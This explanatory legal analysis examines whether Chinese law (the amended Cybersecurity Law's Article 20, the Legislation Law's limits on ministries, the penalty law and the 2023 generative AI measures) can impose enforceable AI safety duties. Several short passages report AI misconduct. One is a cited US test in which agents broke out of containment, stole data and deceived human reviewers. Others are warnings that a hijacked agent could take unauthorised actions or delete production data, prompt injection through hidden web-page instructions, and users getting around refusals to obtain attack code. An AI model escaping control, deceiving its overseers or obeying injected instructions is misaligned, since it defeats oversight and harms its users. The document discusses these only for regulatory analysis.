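# Which Chinese laws can carry AI safety duties: the amended Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the 2023 generative AI measures

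## What makes an AI safety duty enforceable under Chinese law

China has no general AI law. It governs AI through a mix of laws, ministry rules, technical standards and policy papers. Chinese companies build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Whether those companies have a legal duty to keep a model from helping with a cyberattack or escaping human control depends on provisions that lawmakers wrote mostly for other purposes, such as network security or data handling.

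The gap remained in late 2026. In November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body of China's legislature, adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, revised the Water Law and amended fifteen other laws. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

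In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University favour rules for particular sectors first and a national AI law once conditions are ready. They also want to move the existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into legislation that ranks higher in China's hierarchy of legal norms, so that the rules carry more authority and regulators can enforce them better.

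Until China passes an AI law, anyone who wants to hold a developer to a safety duty has to find an enacted provision from which a regulator can derive and enforce that duty. This legal basis is sometimes called a statutory anchor.

### The ranks of norms

The quickest way to tell the rank of a Chinese norm is to look at who signed it.

The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee passes a law, and the President then signs the order that promulgates it. The Standing Committee adopted the Cybersecurity Law, for example, in November 2016 and amended it on 28 October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. Article 11 of the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists subjects that only a law can govern, including crimes and their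 punishment, so no ministry could make it a crime to release a dangerous model.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which the Premier signs. These regulations can implement a law, as Decree No. 839 does for the Mineral Resources Law (State Council, 2026, gazette of 30 May). They may also cover matters within the State Council's own constitutional powers. The State Council can issue them fairly quickly. *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a revised drafting procedure, in force since July, that calls for a quicker process when a regulation is urgent and narrow in scope.

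Departmental rules rank below both statutes and administrative regulations. Ministries and other central agencies make them, and the head of the agency signs them. China's best-known AI instrument, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is at this rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and generative AI, issued the measures with six other bodies as their joint Order No. 15. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes them as the country's first departmental rules on generative AI. English-language writing often wrongly treats them as a statute. The translated interview with Zhi and Dai calls the rules on security assessment "administrative regulations", although the assessment for generative AI services is in the Interim Measures, one rank lower.

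Companies must follow mandatory national technical standards (GB), but recommended ones (GB/T) are voluntary unless a binding norm requires them. In May 2026 the standards authorities published eight "guiding technical documents", a weaker label than GB or GB/T, on how AI agents connect with one another. Policy documents set out what the government wants. Some give officials quite firm instructions, as the State Council's 2024 opinions on fines do, but a company does not break the law by ignoring a policy document.

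In practice, it is easy to lose track of which documents are enforceable. In Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a list of that May's new norms, the eight agent documents appear in the same numbered column as State Council provisions on outbound investment, a five-agency rule on distributing online content, and a guide to AI ethics and safety from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Only some entries on the list could get a developer into serious trouble if ignored.

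When two norms conflict, the higher one prevails. The State Council may modify or annul a departmental rule that exceeds the ministry's authority or contradicts a law. Under Article 110 of the Legislation Law, a company that thinks an administrative regulation contravenes a law can only recommend that the Standing Committee review it. That article does not cover departmental rules, which ministries file with the State Council for review.

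### What a ministry can do without a law

The main limit is Article 91 of the NPC's Legislation Law, which bars a ministry from using a departmental rule to increase the obligations of citizens or companies unless the rule has a basis in a law or in an administrative regulation, decision or order of the State Council. A statute is the strongest basis for a new duty, but a State Council decision is also sufficient.

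The text is less clear about how specific the grounds must be. Article 1 of the Interim Measures, in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), names four laws as their foundation: those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information protection, and scientific and technological progress. On a generous reading, a law that orders companies to keep networks secure supports any rule that plausibly serves network security, while a strict reading requires each new obligation to carry out a particular clause. The difference matters a lot for frontier models, because hardly anyone drafting a cybersecurity statute in 2016 was thinking about a model that could help design a pathogen.

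A programmatic clause, which sets out what the state supports or will do without requiring anything of companies, is the weakest basis for an enforceable duty. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which covers AI, raises this difficulty.

The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) limits which penalties each type of legislation can create. NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the 2021 revision as the current text. The penalties range from warnings and notices of criticism, through fines and confiscation, to revoked licences, closed businesses and detention. A law may create any of these, but an administrative regulation may not create penalties that restrict personal freedom.

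A ministry has much less power to create penalties. Under Article 13, if a law or administrative regulation already penalises some conduct, a ministry's departmental rule may only add detail within the types and range of penalty set there. If none does, the rule may create a warning, a notice of criticism or a fine up to a limit set by the State Council. Standards and policy documents cannot create penalties.

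Ministries can set only small fines on their own. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on carrying out the revised penalty law, caps these fines at 100,000 yuan, roughly 14,000 US dollars. The cap is 200,000 yuan where the violation concerns people's lives and health or financial security and has had harmful consequences. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to exceed these caps. Even below them, a fine may not exceed what laws and administrative regulations provide for similar violations.

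Those limits still apply. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024), the opinions on fines mentioned above, told departments to implement the 2021 notice and set no new ceiling. It also barred departmental rules from adding a fine where a law already penalises a violation but sets no fine for it, a restriction that matters for AI.

Actual rules often stay well below the maximum. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家市场监督管理总局关于废止和修改部分部门规章的决定* (2025) amended the regulator's rule on online trading, which covers automatic subscription renewals, among other things. For several kinds of breach under the amended rule, officials first apply any law or administrative regulation that deals with the matter. If there is none, they order the trader to correct the breach and may fine it up to 30,000 yuan.

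Confiscation could be a heavier penalty than the fines. Article 28 of the Administrative Penalty Law directs authorities to confiscate gains from a violation, apart from money the offender must return or pay as compensation. If a developer earned a large sum from a model it released in breach of a rule, the regulator might try to treat that revenue as illegal gains. It is uncertain whether the regulator could do so. The developer would argue that it earned the money by selling a useful service and would have earned it anyway had it followed the rule.

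### Five questions for any provision

A provision can be high in rank and still impose nothing on a frontier developer. Five questions help to sort out whether it does:

1. Whom does it bind? A duty on those who offer a service to the public may miss a company that trains a model and uses it only in-house.
2. What must they do? A regulator can check whether a company ran a test or filed a report. It is much harder to check whether a company "attached importance to safety".
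3. What triggers the duty? It could be the release of a model, a certain kind of data, or an accident. If the trigger is an accident, the duty comes too late for some of the dangers at issue.
4. Which authority enforces it?
5. What sanction follows, and does a norm of sufficient rank provide it?

The fourth question is legally the strangest because the most likely enforcer, the CAC, answers to the Communist Party rather than to the State Council, as do its local offices. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, argues that they are therefore not administrative organs in the technical sense. If so, the penalty law would bind them only to the extent that they choose to adopt its requirements. The CAC's own procedural rules adopt remedies such as administrative reconsideration (an internal appeal) and lawsuits, but it remains unclear whether a company could use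 them against the CAC.

The legislature has been changing the law to accommodate bodies of this type. Until 2023 the Legislation Law gave rule-making power to cabinet departments and to agencies directly under the State Council. The 2023 amendment added "bodies prescribed by law". NPC Observer's *Amendments to China’s “Statutory Constitution” of Lawmaking* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. So the limits on fines probably constrain an ordinary ministry more firmly than they do the CAC acting alone. When the CAC issues a rule together with several ministries, as it did in 2023, the limits still apply at least to the ministries.

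### Capability risk and content control

A provision may pass all five tests and still not address capability risk, the danger from what a model can do or help others do, such as breaking into computer systems, aiding work on weapons or escaping human control. Much of China's regulation of online services is content control, which limits what information people and companies may produce or spread, including on political and moral grounds.

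If a user gets a small chatbot on a popular app to write a mocking poem about a national leader, and thousands of people share it, the case is entirely a matter of content control. The chatbot could not hack anything. The danger is far greater if a company tests a much stronger model, and the model finds an unknown flaw in a power grid's software and writes working code to exploit it. But if the company has shown that model to nobody outside its own engineering team, a rule on spreading information would barely apply, because no member of the public has read anything the model wrote.

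Sometimes the same answer is both forbidden content and a safety risk. A chatbot that gives a stranger accurate instructions for making a nerve agent has produced forbidden text and helped with a weapon. A content rule may well require the company to block that answer, but the company can comply by adding a filter. The knowledge stays in the model, available to anyone who gets around the filter or steals the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves).

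What triggers a duty often shows which of the two concerns its drafters had in mind. The Library of Congress (2023) explains that the Interim Measures require a security assessment from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A chatbot on a popular app plausibly qualifies. The ability to attack a power grid would not by itself qualify a model, because the phrase concerns influence over the public.

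### An imagined rule on testing before release

Suppose that the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issue a departmental rule. The rule requires any company that has trained a frontier model to test, before release, whether the model can carry out a network intrusion or give working help with a biological weapon, and to file the results with the CAC. This answers the first four questions well, because the rule binds developers, requires them to test and file, applies at release and has a named enforcer. It also directly addresses capability risk. It leaves open whether the two agencies may impose the duty at all, and what they can do to a company that ignores it.

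The rule fails if no higher norm supports it, because testing is a new obligation and Article 91 requires grounds for one. The State Council could annul the rule for exceeding the agencies' authority. A State Council decision would count as grounds. The penalty law lets ministries set small fines where no law or administrative regulation exists, and a State Council decision is neither. So if the State Council decided that frontier models need dangerous-capability tests, the agencies could require the tests and set their own light penalties. The market regulator's rule on online trading suggests another route. Consumer law already covers that field, and the regulator set its own small fine for the particular breaches that higher norms leave out.

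| What stands above the rule | Can the rule require the tests? | What a company risks by skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Nothing with a secure legal footing |
| A State Council decision | Yes | A warning, a notice of criticism, or a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| A law that requires tests, with a warning as the only penalty | Yes | A warning |
| A law that requires tests, with no penalty | Yes | Doubtful under the rule alone; an administrative regulation could supply penalties |
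| A law that requires tests, with large fines and suspension of business | Yes | Those fines and suspension |

With only a cabinet decision behind them, the agencies could still order a company to run the missing tests, and that order would have some force of its own. They could not suspend its business, because a departmental rule cannot create that penalty and the 2021 notice forbids drafters from introducing a penalty under the name of another administrative measure. They also could not fine the company twice for the same violation. The 200,000-yuan band would rarely apply, because it requires harmful consequences. A company that releases an untested model that is good at designing pathogens endangers many lives, but the fine is capped at 100,000 yuan until somebody is harmed, and a developer in a hurry might simply pay it.

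A law with weak or no penalties could leave the agencies less able to impose fines than a cabinet decision would. If the Standing Committee required the tests but provided only a warning, the 2024 opinions would stop the agencies from adding even a small fine. If the law provided no penalty at all, Article 11 of the Administrative Penalty Law would expressly allow the State Council to add one by administrative regulation, but Article 13 gives ministries no such express power.

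Enforcement would change most if the law itself contained both the duty and serious penalties. Suppose the Standing Committee enacted a clause requiring developers of frontier models to test for dangerous capabilities under detailed measures from the CAC, with fines of up to ten million yuan and suspension of business for those who did not. The CAC's departmental rule would then fill in the details, as such rules are meant to, by specifying the tests, the results that count as dangerous and the form of the filing. The penalties would come from the law. The CAC would also face a deadline under Article 66 of the Legislation Law, which gives an agency directed by a law to write supporting rules one year from the law's effective date, unless the law provides otherwise. The agency must explain any delay to the Standing Committee.

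## What Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law says and does

Article 20, the Cybersecurity Law's only provision on AI, commits the state to support AI research and to strengthen supervision of AI risks. The Standing Committee added it in the amendment of October 2025, and commentators have since disagreed about whether it imposes any duties on companies. Its wording imposes none, and nothing else in the law requires testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is less clear whether a ministry could use Article 20 as the legal basis for a rule that imposes duties on companies.

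### The text, clause by clause

Article 20 has two paragraphs, and the first begins with support for the AI industry. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state supports basic AI research and work on key technologies such as algorithms, and advances infrastructure such as training data and computing power. If these promises have any effect on frontier models, it is probably to make them arrive sooner.

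Article 20 also provides that the state "improves AI ethical norms", but it does not specify who writes those norms, what they cover or whether companies have to follow them.

Under the clause that matters most for safety, the state strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The clause doesn't list the risks, so they could include a leaked customer database, a wave of fake videos and a model that can write working attack code. It is therefore not limited to content control, and on a generous reading it covers dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't require any particular agency to do the monitoring or developers to hand over models for assessment, and it sets no consequences for a model that does badly.

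The paragraph ends with the application and "healthy development" of AI, a phrase the State Council also uses for its planned AI legislation.

The second paragraph declares state support for new ways of managing cybersecurity and for using AI to protect networks. A bank might, for instance, have a model search its own systems for flaws. Attackers could use the same capability, but the paragraph deals only with defence. The wording is mostly carried over from the 2016 law, which had a very similar sentence about "new network technologies" in the second paragraph of Article 18. The amending decision, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, deleted that paragraph and put the version with AI into Article 20.

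### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese for "cybersecurity" (*wangluo anquan*) and in the name of the Work Safety Law, which deals with accidents in workplaces such as mines and factories. English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm that an AI system may itself cause, for example by pursuing a goal nobody intended, from security, which concerns protection from hostile people, such as someone trying to steal a model's weights.

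The word *anquan* in Article 20 can mean "security" or "safety", and translators differ on which to use. CSET has "security supervision", and LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) has "security regulation". Geopolitechs and Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) use "safety supervision", while China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) has "safety oversight". An earlier draft used *anquan* twice in this passage, and Xinhua's report on that draft, *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), translated it once as "security" and once as "safety" in the same sentence.

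The choice could affect which dangers the state has committed itself to supervise. Suppose a model helps a biology student make a virus more infectious, without harming any network. Article 76 defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks running reliably and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data. "Security supervision" in Article 20 would cover the model if *anquan* has its wide sense, but not if the phrase means supervision of cybersecurity.

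The wording of Article 20 gives some support to the wide sense. The drafters wrote *anquan* alone in the first paragraph and the full term for cybersecurity in the second, which suggests that they meant different things by them. The rest of the law supports the narrow sense, since Article 2 applies the law to the building, running and use of networks and to the supervision of cybersecurity.

In practice, even the narrow sense may stretch quite far. Xie Yongjiang (2026), in *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全*, a commentary for Legal Daily, describes a safety test in the United States in July in which AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, stole data and deceived human reviewers. Xie presents the new AI clause as part of China's response to such risks. Xie worries that attackers will use these agents against networks, so the argument is about cybersecurity, but it is also plainly about what a model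 can do. Hacking therefore fits either translation, unlike the virus, which fits only the wide one.

The translations also differ on whether the state "shall support" AI research, as LexisNexis and Geopolitechs write, or "supports" it, as CSET writes. The Chinese sentence has no word for "shall". When the law imposes a duty on companies, it normally uses *yingdang* (应当), the standard statutory term for "shall" or "must". A reader of the "shall" translations might therefore mistake Article 20 for one of those duties, although even with "shall" the sentence is about the state.

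### How the article entered the bill

The AI article was added late. The Party's central cyberspace office, which is the CAC under another name, consulted the public on amending the law in September 2022 and again in spring 2025, according to NPC Observer. The Standing Committee first read the bill in September 2025. That version followed the spring draft and dealt with liability and fines, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025). Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the bill had no AI content at that stage.

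Some members of the Standing Committee, local authorities and members of the public then asked for the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the bill article by article on 28 September, with CAC officials attending, and met again on 15 October. Its report of 24 October, which Geopolitechs also translates, recommended a new article on AI. The Standing Committee adopted the law four days later. The 30-day public comment period had covered a bill without the article, so the public had no formal chance to comment on its wording.

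Legislators gave general reasons for Article 20. The committee's report mentions support for innovation, infrastructure, "risk prevention" and healthy development. Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, told reporters on 23 October that new technologies such as AI had brought new challenges to cybersecurity and that cybercrime was frequent. In China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025), Wang presents Article 20 as a way to balance technological development with security. After the vote, an official of the same commission wrote that the AI provisions "actively responded to" practical needs. None of these sources mentions weapons or loss of human control.

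Wang also called the article a "provision of principle" (原则性规定), according to *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. This is probably the best evidence of the drafters' intent, because Wang's commission was one of the amendment's two principal drafters and described the article to the press before legislators voted on it.

The wording changed slightly in the last four days. In the committee's version, the state would monitor and assess "safety risk" and would "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The final text refers only to "risk", drops the promise to innovate in supervision and adds the "application" of AI to the things the state promotes. Like the committee's version, it does not mention developers. It is unclear how much these changes matter. Removing "safety" (*anquan*) before "risk" might widen the range of risks covered,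 or it may only have been meant to shorten the sentence.

### Whether the article binds anyone

Article 20 looks very weak beside Article 40, which contains a binding duty to assess risk. But Article 40 applies to a different group, the operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy and finance whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public.

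| Question | Article 20, on AI | Article 40, on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The state | Operators of critical information infrastructure |
| What must they do? | Strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision | Test the security of their networks, then submit the results and planned improvements |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing specific | The calendar: at least one test a year |
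| Which authority enforces it? | None named | The department in charge of protecting infrastructure in that field |
| What sanction follows? | None | A warning and fines under Article 61 |

Article 9 partly fills the gap about which authority is in charge, because it makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work and related supervision. The CAC would presumably take the lead on AI as well, but Article 20 would still give it nothing to enforce against a company.

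The chapter on legal liability, Articles 61 to 75, attaches penalties to particular numbered articles, and neither Article 20 nor any other article in Chapter II, on the support and promotion of cybersecurity, is among them. The liability chapter also has general provisions under which violations of the law go into public credit records (Article 70) and offenders who harm others bear civil liability (Article 75). Neither applies here, because Article 20 imposes no duty on companies that they could violate. The closest thing to a sanction is Article 74, which provides for disciplinary action against regulators' staff who neglect their duties. An official who ignored a known AI danger might in theory face discipline under it, but the developer would not.

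### The competing readings

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, came to much the same conclusion soon after the vote. In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, it treats the article mainly as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers. It adds that the article does not directly address specific risks such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

Concordia AI relies largely on the article's place in Chapter II, which it describes as a chapter about general actions by the state. This is a good reason but not a conclusive one, because the same chapter also imposes a duty on someone other than a government. Article 21 requires the mass media to educate the public about cybersecurity. The better argument is that Article 20 contains no sentence imposing a duty on AI companies.

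A client alert from the American law firm Haynes Boone, *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026), lists among its key takeaways that the amendment requires operators, including foreign ones, to "consider and deploy risk control mechanisms" throughout AI development. That is wrong as a description of Article 20, which the alert quotes in full and which does not mention operators. The advice may still be sensible. A company that already keeps records of its risk controls will find it easier to comply with later rules, and other provisions may well require some of those controls now.

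*China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (Library of Congress, 2026) understates Article 20. It describes the article as a declaration of state support for AI research, infrastructure and cyber defence, and omits the references to risk monitoring and supervision. Those references impose no duty on companies, but regulators can cite them.

Zhang Yanlai, director of Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, takes roughly that view. Caixin Global reports Zhang as saying that the clause provides a legal foundation for future AI safety rules, and that adding AI clauses to existing laws is practical while a comprehensive AI law is not ready. This does not really conflict with Concordia AI's view, because a clause can provide a foundation for later rules without binding anyone itself.

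Zou Xuegeng (2026), an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that earlier departmental rules, including the 2023 Interim Measures, had already established the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. In Zou's view, the amendment then confirmed the governance experience scattered across those rules and wrote it into statute. This would matter if it meant that the obligations in the rules now had the rank of law, because nobody could then object that they came only from a ministry.

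The text of Article 20 does not support a claim this strong. The Interim Measures require some providers to undergo a security assessment, and Article 20 has no equivalent. The legislature carried only the principle over from the Measures into the statute, which may be all that Zou means. Zou's examples of AI companies' obligations and liabilities come from other sources, mainly an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 and the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

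Zhi Zhenfeng's position shows the same limit. In the Legal Daily interview of July 2026, Zhi says the new clause has provided a "solid legal basis" (坚实的法律依据) for the healthy development of AI and for technology that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable. But in the same interview Zhi asks for higher-ranking legislation on algorithm registration and security assessment, and there would be much less reason to ask if Article 20 had already given those systems the force of a statute.

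### Whether a ministry could build a duty on it

Article 91 of the Legislation Law poses a problem for Zhang's idea of a foundation, because it requires a ministry to base any new obligation on a higher-ranking norm. Article 20 is part of a law, but it is only a programmatic clause.

Chinese commentators use the term "higher law" quite freely. Fang Yu (2026), in *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革*, calls the Cybersecurity Law an important "higher-law basis" (上位法依据) and says Article 20 sets out the basic approach of future AI governance. Xie places Article 20 with the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law in a higher-law framework for governing AI. But Fang applies the term to the whole Cybersecurity Law, which contains many firm duties, and Xie applies it to three laws together. Neither use amounts to arguing that Article 20 alone would let a ministry create a new obligation.

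The CAC could reasonably argue that Article 20 lets it impose duties on developers. Supervision implies that developers must answer to the state, which can hardly assess a model's risks if the developer keeps everything secret. A rule requiring developers to test their models and file the results would therefore be a natural way to carry out the instruction to strengthen assessment. The CAC could also point to the Interim Measures, which imposed duties on providers before Article 20 existed, based only on more general laws.

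This argument justifies too much. Under Article 20, the state also "improves AI ethical norms." By the same logic, a ministry could turn any ethical expectation about AI into a legal obligation, and Article 91 would restrict almost nothing.

Article 20 does not delegate rule-making to any government body, although other articles of the Cybersecurity Law do. Under Article 39, operators of critical infrastructure that need to send personal information or important data abroad must undergo a security assessment, following measures that the CAC writes with State Council departments. Article 33 leaves the scope of critical infrastructure to the State Council.

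A strict lawyer should find these objections more convincing than the case for the CAC. They might not trouble the CAC much, because it could cite Article 20 alongside the law's binding duties on network operators, as a reason to apply those duties to AI. This would work fairly well for a model that can hack, but badly for one that can help design a pathogen, because duties about networks have little to do with that danger and Article 20 would have to support the rule almost by itself.

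Penalties would also be awkward, because Article 20 sets none that a rule could apply. The agencies would have to rely on the small fines that ministries may create where no law or administrative regulation yet exists. They would then have to argue that Article 20 covers AI risk well enough to support a duty, but not well enough to count as an existing law on the subject for the purpose of fines.

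## Applying the Cybersecurity Law's binding duties to AI developers

The Cybersecurity Law's main security duties on companies are in Chapter III, which does not mention AI. They still bind nearly every AI developer in China, because they apply to anyone who runs a computer network. The fines for breaking them now go up to 10 million yuan, about 1.4 million US dollars. Because the duties are meant to protect networks, they can cover a model that hacks or is hacked, but hardly any other capability risk.

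### Network operators and network products

In CSET's translation, Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers or other terminals and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information under certain rules. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages such a system or provides network services. The law firm Zhong Lun concludes in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* that many kinds of company are likely to qualify as network operators, whatever their industry.

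Under this definition, an AI developer with its own cluster of training chips is a network operator as soon as it switches the cluster on, even if it has no users. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by keeping its strongest model in-house, as it could if they applied only to public services. A developer that rents all its computing power has a slightly better argument that it isn't a network operator, since the cloud company owns the machines. But the developer still manages the system it runs on them, and it probably has an office network too.

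The duties on "network products and services" cover less, and Article 76 does not define the phrase. A chatbot is a network service on any ordinary reading, and so is a model that customers call over the internet. Open-weight models, which people download and run on their own machines, are harder to classify. They resemble software, which can be a network product, but a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. If only the developer's own engineers use a model, the developer isn't providing it to anyone, and these duties probably do not apply.

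### Protection by rank

Article 23 requires operators to protect their networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and their data from leaks and theft. The protection required depends on the network's rank. A translator's note in the CSET version explains the five ranks by the harm a successful attack would do. An attack on a rank 1 network would harm only particular people and organisations, while an attack on a rank 5 network would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security.

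The duties are quite concrete, and a regulator can check all of them. Operators must adopt security procedures and name a person responsible for them. They must also defend against viruses and intrusions, monitor the network, keep logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt data.

For an AI developer, Article 23 mainly covers attacks on the model, such as tampering with its training data or stealing its weights (which the Data Security Law may also cover). The logs could also help if an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) starts to misbehave inside the company's network.

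A network's rank does not depend on what the models it holds can do. Officials could argue that a network holding a very dangerous model deserves a high rank, because theft of the model would threaten national security. That reading seems sensible, but it would only oblige the developer to guard the model better, not to find out whether the model was dangerous.

Article 23 ends with a catch-all requiring operators to perform "other obligations prescribed by laws and administrative regulations", a phrase that excludes departmental rules. The State Council could therefore add an obligation by regulation, and regulators could enforce it with the fines that already back Article 23. The obligation would have to concern network protection, so it could require developers to contain hacking agents but not to test whether their models help users with pathogens.

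### Defects and "other risks"

Under Article 24, a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product or service must fix them immediately, tell users and report to the authorities. The natural reading of the Chinese text is that the other risks must resemble defects and vulnerabilities, because it follows those two terms with *deng* (等), "and the like". The English wording alone could seem to cover almost any AI danger.

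A flaw that lets a web page take over a customer's AI agent through hidden instructions would plainly count. Chinese authorities already treat some agent failures as security problems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, later updated) describes the official reaction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions, faulty configuration or a malicious takeover could lead the agent to take unauthorised actions. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. These were warnings to users, not findings that anyone had broken Article 24.

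A model's hacking skill is harder to call a defect. Zhang and colleagues also describe a November 2025 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code. A developer could reply that a model that writes good code is working as designed. That reply is weaker if the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and users can easily get around the refusal, because a failed safeguard looks much more like a defect.

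The duty begins only when the provider discovers the problem, and Article 24 does not require it to look. A developer that tests its models thoroughly may therefore have a lot to report, which it could avoid by never testing. This gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, which often stay hidden until somebody does.

Article 25 comes closer to requiring a test before release. Suppliers of key network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products must have them certified or tested before sale. The CAC and other departments draw up a catalogue of the products covered. An AI tool for finding flaws in networks might belong in it, but a general-purpose model is not an obvious candidate. The test also checks products against mandatory national standards, so those standards would have to cover dangerous capabilities before the test could address them.

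### Incident plans and reports

Article 27 requires network operators to have an emergency plan and to deal promptly with vulnerabilities, viruses and intrusions. If an incident endangers cybersecurity, they must activate the plan, limit the damage and report the incident.

The CAC set out the details of the reporting duty in rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. As Mayer Brown explains in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the rules do not create new substantive obligations, which come mainly from the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The rules also leave penalties to higher-ranking legislation. This makes them much easier to defend under Article 91 of the Legislation Law than a rule that relied on Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law alone.

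Yang (2025), in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, summarises the definition of an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or its data, with adverse effects on the state, society or the economy. The cause may be human action, a cyberattack, a software defect or something else. Damage done by an AI agent acting by itself, with no attacker involved, fits this definition easily.

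The rules sort incidents into four levels. These are the thresholds most likely to matter to an ordinary company, as Yang lists them:

| Level | Direct losses above | People whose personal data leaks | People affected by disruption to transport or utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 100 million yuan | 100 million | 10 million |
| Major | 20 million yuan | 10 million | 1 million |
| Relatively significant | 5 million yuan | 1 million | 100,000 |
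| General | Anything smaller | Anything smaller | Anything smaller |

Meeting one threshold is enough. Other criteria cover leaks of important data, failures of critical infrastructure and outages of government websites.

Zhong Lun reads the rules as requiring reports only for incidents rated "relatively significant" or higher. The official reporting website has no option for lower-level "general" incidents, but the rules don't expressly exempt them, so Yang suggests that careful companies may want to report them until the CAC clarifies the point.

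An ordinary company has four hours from detection to report an incident to the cyberspace office of its province. The limit is one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure, and two hours for central Party and state bodies and the units directly under them. If the company does not yet know the cause of the incident or its likely course, it can send the basic facts first. Sources differ on the deadline for the rest. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives 24 hours, while the official form, in Yang's translation, gives 72 hours after the first report. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the end of the response.

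Nearly all these thresholds measure damage that has already happened. If an agent escapes from a test and engineers stop it ten minutes later, before it harms anything, the company probably has nothing to report, although a safety regulator would want to know. Discovering that a model can help design a pathogen does not count as an incident. The annex to the rules does cover content control, since an incident can count as relatively significant if it leads a city government's information system to spread harmful information that people repost 1,000 times.

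### The guide to AI emergencies

TC260 published a guide in September 2025 that applies the same approach to AI. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* reports that TC260 adopted the guide on 15 September to implement the 2023 Interim Measures. The guide is for providers of generative AI services and the departments that respond to incidents.

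The guide has ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues trace the categories to GB/T 20986-2023, the recommended standard that also underlies the CAC's reporting rules. Three of them get most of the attention in summaries of the guide:

- Content incidents are outputs of harmful or illegal information. One of the guide's examples, which AI Safety in China quotes, is a model that shares techniques for hacking or data theft.
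- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

The guide covers models that teach people hacking techniques, but it treats this as a content problem, so a filter might be enough. It recommends keeping keyword libraries.

Under the guide, providers grade an incident from Level 1 ("especially major") to Level 4 ("general"), based on the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2. Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately. They should also set up a response team, run drills, monitor inputs and outputs in real time, and be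 ready to suspend the service or retrain the model. The guide does not mention loss of human control or other dangerous misuse, apart from brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks.

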